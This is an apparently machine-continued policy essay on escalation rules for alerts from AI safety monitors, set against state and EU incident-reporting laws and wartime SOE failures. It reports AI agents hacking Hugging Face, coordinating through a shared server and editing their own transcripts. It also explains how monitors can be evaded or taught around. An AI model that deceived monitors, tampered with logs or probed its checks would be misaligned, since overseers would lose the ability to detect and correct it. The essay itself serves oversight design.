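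New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It copies most of California's definitions but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when a developer either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. The second condition prevents a company from gaining time by putting off a conclusion. It would have covered N Section, which never concluded that its radios were in German hands.

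Both states require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to incidents. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A company that wrote a 30-minute pause into its framework would therefore be legally required to carry it out, which also gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

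Illinois comes closest to examining the response itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Among other things, the auditor assesses whether the company has given its senior safety staff enough power to do their job. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the person who receives an alarm can stop a run. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the fine for skipping the audit at up to $1 million the first time. That is small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the act's threshold for a "large" developer.

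In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026. The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the Hugging Face case better than the American definitions do. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) adds that companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

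| Rule | Response to an internal alarm | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | For the most severe alerts, paged staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Not covered by this rule |
| Anthropic's policy | No deadline or named decision-maker for monitor alerts in its governance section | Public risk reports every three to six months |
| California | The company describes its own procedure and must follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
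| New York | As in California, with fines for breaking the procedure | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois | As in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU code | Clear responsibility for overseeing risks, at senior level where appropriate | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Reporting laws can still affect decisions indirectly, since a manager who expects to explain an incident to the state may take the alarm that preceded it more seriously. But outsiders will learn little from the reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and companies may black out trade secrets even in the copies sent to legislators.

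### Pause first, then justify carrying on

An officer at SOE could override a warning by doing nothing. If he put the telegram aside or never read its top line, the next aircraft would still leave. A better rule would make inaction safe by stopping the activity when a severe alert arrives and letting it restart only when someone gives a reason.

The reason for restarting a run should be new information, because a pause that just runs out, as Charles Blizard's did, achieves little. A repair is also not enough if the agents stay the same, as they did at OpenAI in July. Whoever restarts the run should therefore have to state what caused the alarm and what has changed since.

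Researchers could fairly object that pauses also do harm, especially when the test is itself safety work, as OpenAI's was. If pausing is the default, a badly tuned monitor can also stop all work at a laboratory.

Most of this harm depends on how many runs the pause covers. If one agent tries a strange command in a sealed sandbox, stopping that agent is enough. But when agents are exchanging notes through a shared server, stopping one leaves the others running, so the pause has to cover every run that can reach the server.

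### A thousand alerts a day

A rule that works for one alarm a week may fail at a thousand a day. If a company carries out a million runs a day, ten of them harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about nine correct alarms and 1,000 false ones each day.

Each day, the monitor flags nine harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 84 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and reviewers who find nothing wrong in the first hundred will probably be less careful with the next.

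Now add a second filter, perhaps a slower and more capable AI model, that keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones:

| | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alerts | Review time | Share of harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 | 84 hours | 90% |
| With second filter | about 8 | about 50 | about 58 | just under 5 hours | 81% |

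One person can now review the alerts, and about one alert in seven is real. But the two filters together catch only 81% of harmful runs (0.9 × 0.9), so nearly two a day get through instead of one.

Those percentages assume that a reviewer recognises every real alert, which is unlikely with a list of 1,009. The second filter is worth having if the shorter list makes reviewers at least 11% more likely to recognise a real alert, because 90 ÷ 81 is about 1.11. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the share that testers blocked fell by more than two thirds over a long session. If fatigue affects alert reviewers even half as strongly, the second filter is well worth having.

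Companies already use filters this way. A 2024 plan on the web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggested scanning for misuse with a small, cheap model and passing anything suspicious to a stronger one.

The company could also pause all 1,009 runs automatically and let the second filter release about 951 of them within minutes. This would briefly hold up one run in a thousand, and people would examine only the 58 still on hold. In this example, reviewers' time is scarce and pauses cause little disruption, so there is little reason to wait for a person before pausing a single run. Halting a whole evaluation is much more disruptive, and a person should normally confirm the decision soon after the halt.

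The example is less reassuring if its assumptions are wrong. If only one run a day is harmful, the second filter still passes about 50 false alerts, and only about one alert in 63 is real. The company cannot know the true number of harmful runs, because it sees only those that somebody catches. The multiplication also assumes that the second filter catches at least its usual share of the harmful runs it receives. If one disguise fools both filters, all ten of a day's harmful runs might go undetected.

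### Who decides, and how soon

The people running a project should not decide whether an alarm about it is serious. N Section made that decision about its own agents. The project's staff should still give evidence, because they may notice what others miss, as France Antelme did with the false messages from Gilbert Norman's radio.

Independence alone is not enough. On-call responders advised letting the June test continue, though nothing suggests that they owned it. An independent person with no rule to apply may defer to the project's experts, or hesitate to interrupt a colleague's work over something that might be harmless. The default pause helps because the responder only has to leave it in place.

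OpenAI's plan is ambiguous on this point. OpenAI expects "safety, security and research teams" to make the decision, and the research team might be the one whose run is on hold. A clearer rule would give the decision to a named safety or security officer on each shift, with a deputy.

The deadline should run from the moment the monitor raises the alert, since otherwise an unread message never becomes overdue. In those thirty minutes, the officer only has to decide whether there is clear proof of a false alarm, since understanding a complicated incident would take longer. If there is no such proof, the pause continues, and the question passes to someone more senior, say after a day, and to the board's safety committee after a week.

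A deadline can also tempt people to dismiss an alert quickly so that work can resume. The project's staff will be the most tempted, which is another reason not to let them decide.

### Check through a separate channel

London used radios that the Germans might control to ask suspect operators about their security checks. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to ask the model what it was doing and accept the answer, or to rely on a log that it could have edited, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts.

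An investigator should compare the model's account with records the model cannot reach, such as traffic logs from separate network equipment. OpenAI is adding sensors to the computers that host its sandboxes, along with a second, independent set of network controls. Other companies may also have relevant records. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, but the two companies did not connect their evidence until 20 July. The EU code asks companies to give outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and this might have helped the two companies connect their evidence sooner.

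A separate check can still mislead. When F Section sent questions about Noor Inayat Khan's family to her captured radio, the Germans found the answers. A second AI model built by the same company may miss the same problems as the first, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Before running a check, the investigator should estimate how likely a misbehaving system would be to pass it. If that is quite likely, a pass is no reason to end the pause.

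### Write down every override

Anyone who lets work continue despite an alarm should write a short note that names the person who decided and gives the innocent explanation they accepted. The note should also list any known facts that the explanation leaves out, and say what should happen next if the explanation is right.

That last item requires anyone who excuses an alarm to make a prediction that others can check. With a note predicting that Huub Lauwers's security check would return once reception improved, N Section would have had a reminder to look for it. The OpenAI responders who let the June test continue would have had to write down what they thought the message board was for. The leaders handling the July outage, who did not know about the board, could then have read about it before they restarted the tests.

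European regulators have a similar concern. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the early signs of an incident as "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost", and reports that the Commission wants companies to document relevant information before anything serious happens.

Lawyers may dislike these notes, because a plaintiff could use them to show that the company knew about a danger. State attorneys general have already told OpenAI to preserve its records of staff concerns. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. Staff who fear a lawsuit may write vague notes or settle the matter by phone. Managers can reduce that fear by punishing people for failing to write a note but not for an honest judgement that turned out wrong, though some of the legal risk will remain.

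### Count alerts together

Neither N Section nor OpenAI seems to have combined its separate warnings in time. A single register of alerts, searchable by server, model and method, would let each responder see what others had found. OpenAI is introducing a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems, which should make such a register easier to build.

A register can also reveal patterns among alerts that look trivial on their own. Suppose a company dismisses an average of two alerts a day about its software server. If the alerts are unrelated, eight or more will occur on the same day only about once in two and a half years. A day with eight therefore deserves a closer look, even if a reviewer can plausibly explain each one.

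The excuses might all be true. A faulty software update can set off dozens of harmless alerts at once, so a cluster shows that the alerts share a cause, but not that the cause is dangerous. Secrecy is a harder problem. AI companies limit who knows about unreleased models, much as SOE limited who knew about captured radios. A company could hide the model's name and purpose in the register and still let every responder see that agents had been misusing the server.

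### Plant test alarms

Severe alarms should be rare, so the people who handle them get little practice. The company can plant realistic false alarms at unannounced times and record whether the right person heard, whether the run stopped and how long it took. OpenAI plans to test its technical controls with automated "probers", which will show whether the software raises an alert but not whether a tired responder acts on it.

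A few tests are weak evidence that responders are reliable. If responders handle all 20 planted alarms correctly, they might still be failing about 14% of the time, because a team with that failure rate has roughly a 5% chance of a perfect score. After 100 successes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate, by the same reasoning, is about 3%.

The worst risk is that someone treats a real alarm as a drill, so staff should have to complete the pause before anyone tells them the alarm was a test. People may also learn to recognise the planted alarms, so a different team should write them, using details from past incidents. Each drill interrupts work, though the company can limit this by planting most alarms in runs set up for the purpose.

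### Keep the suspect away from the alarm

Escalation rules should prevent anyone under suspicion from disabling the alarm or learning how to avoid setting it off. London gave the Germans this kind of help when it sent a message to Norman's captured radio saying that a security check was missing. In an AI company, the team whose run is on hold should not be able to switch off the monitor or make it less sensitive, and the model should not receive information about which of its actions set off the alarm. Training a model against its monitor can teach it to hide the behaviour the monitor looks for instead of stopping that behaviour.

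This is hard to follow strictly, because monitors raise false alarms that engineers have to correct, and models have to learn what they did wrong. Claude Code's classifier, for example, sends its refusals back to Claude. Such feedback makes sense for clumsy mistakes, but it could also show an evasive model where the limits are.

For a severe alert, the rule could require the investigation to finish before anyone changes the monitor or retrains the model. Someone outside the project would then approve the change, and the old version of the monitor would keep running for a while so staff could see which alerts had disappeared.

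### Send the alarms to an outside evaluator

Everyone mentioned so far works for the company. An outside evaluator with a desk there and access to its systems could receive a copy of every severe alert and every note explaining an override. The evaluator would lose much less than the company by concluding that a valuable model was misbehaving.

The evaluator would need to see the alerts themselves, not summaries like those that kept Colonel de Bruijne from learning about the missing checks. Outside investigators who arrive after an incident can face similar limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, which still excludes the warning in May.

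Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are a useful starting point for choosing evaluators to receive alarms. Anthropic says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for income, and should have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. But it asks reviewers to comment within 30 days on reports that appear every few months, while evaluators would have to read alarms the same day they receive them.

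It is less clear how much power outside evaluators should have. If they could stop any run, they would share responsibility for the company's decisions, often without knowing enough about the work. A more modest rule would let them extend a pause by a day and take a disputed override directly to the board. In June, a day's delay and one more reader might have been enough to prompt someone to ask what the agents were writing to each other.

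Evaluators are also under pressure, because the company can decide not to invite them back and a harsh report may put off other companies, as METR's investigators feared. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. For now, the evaluator's contract would have to provide that protection, for example by barring the company from cutting off access because of a warning the evaluator passed on.
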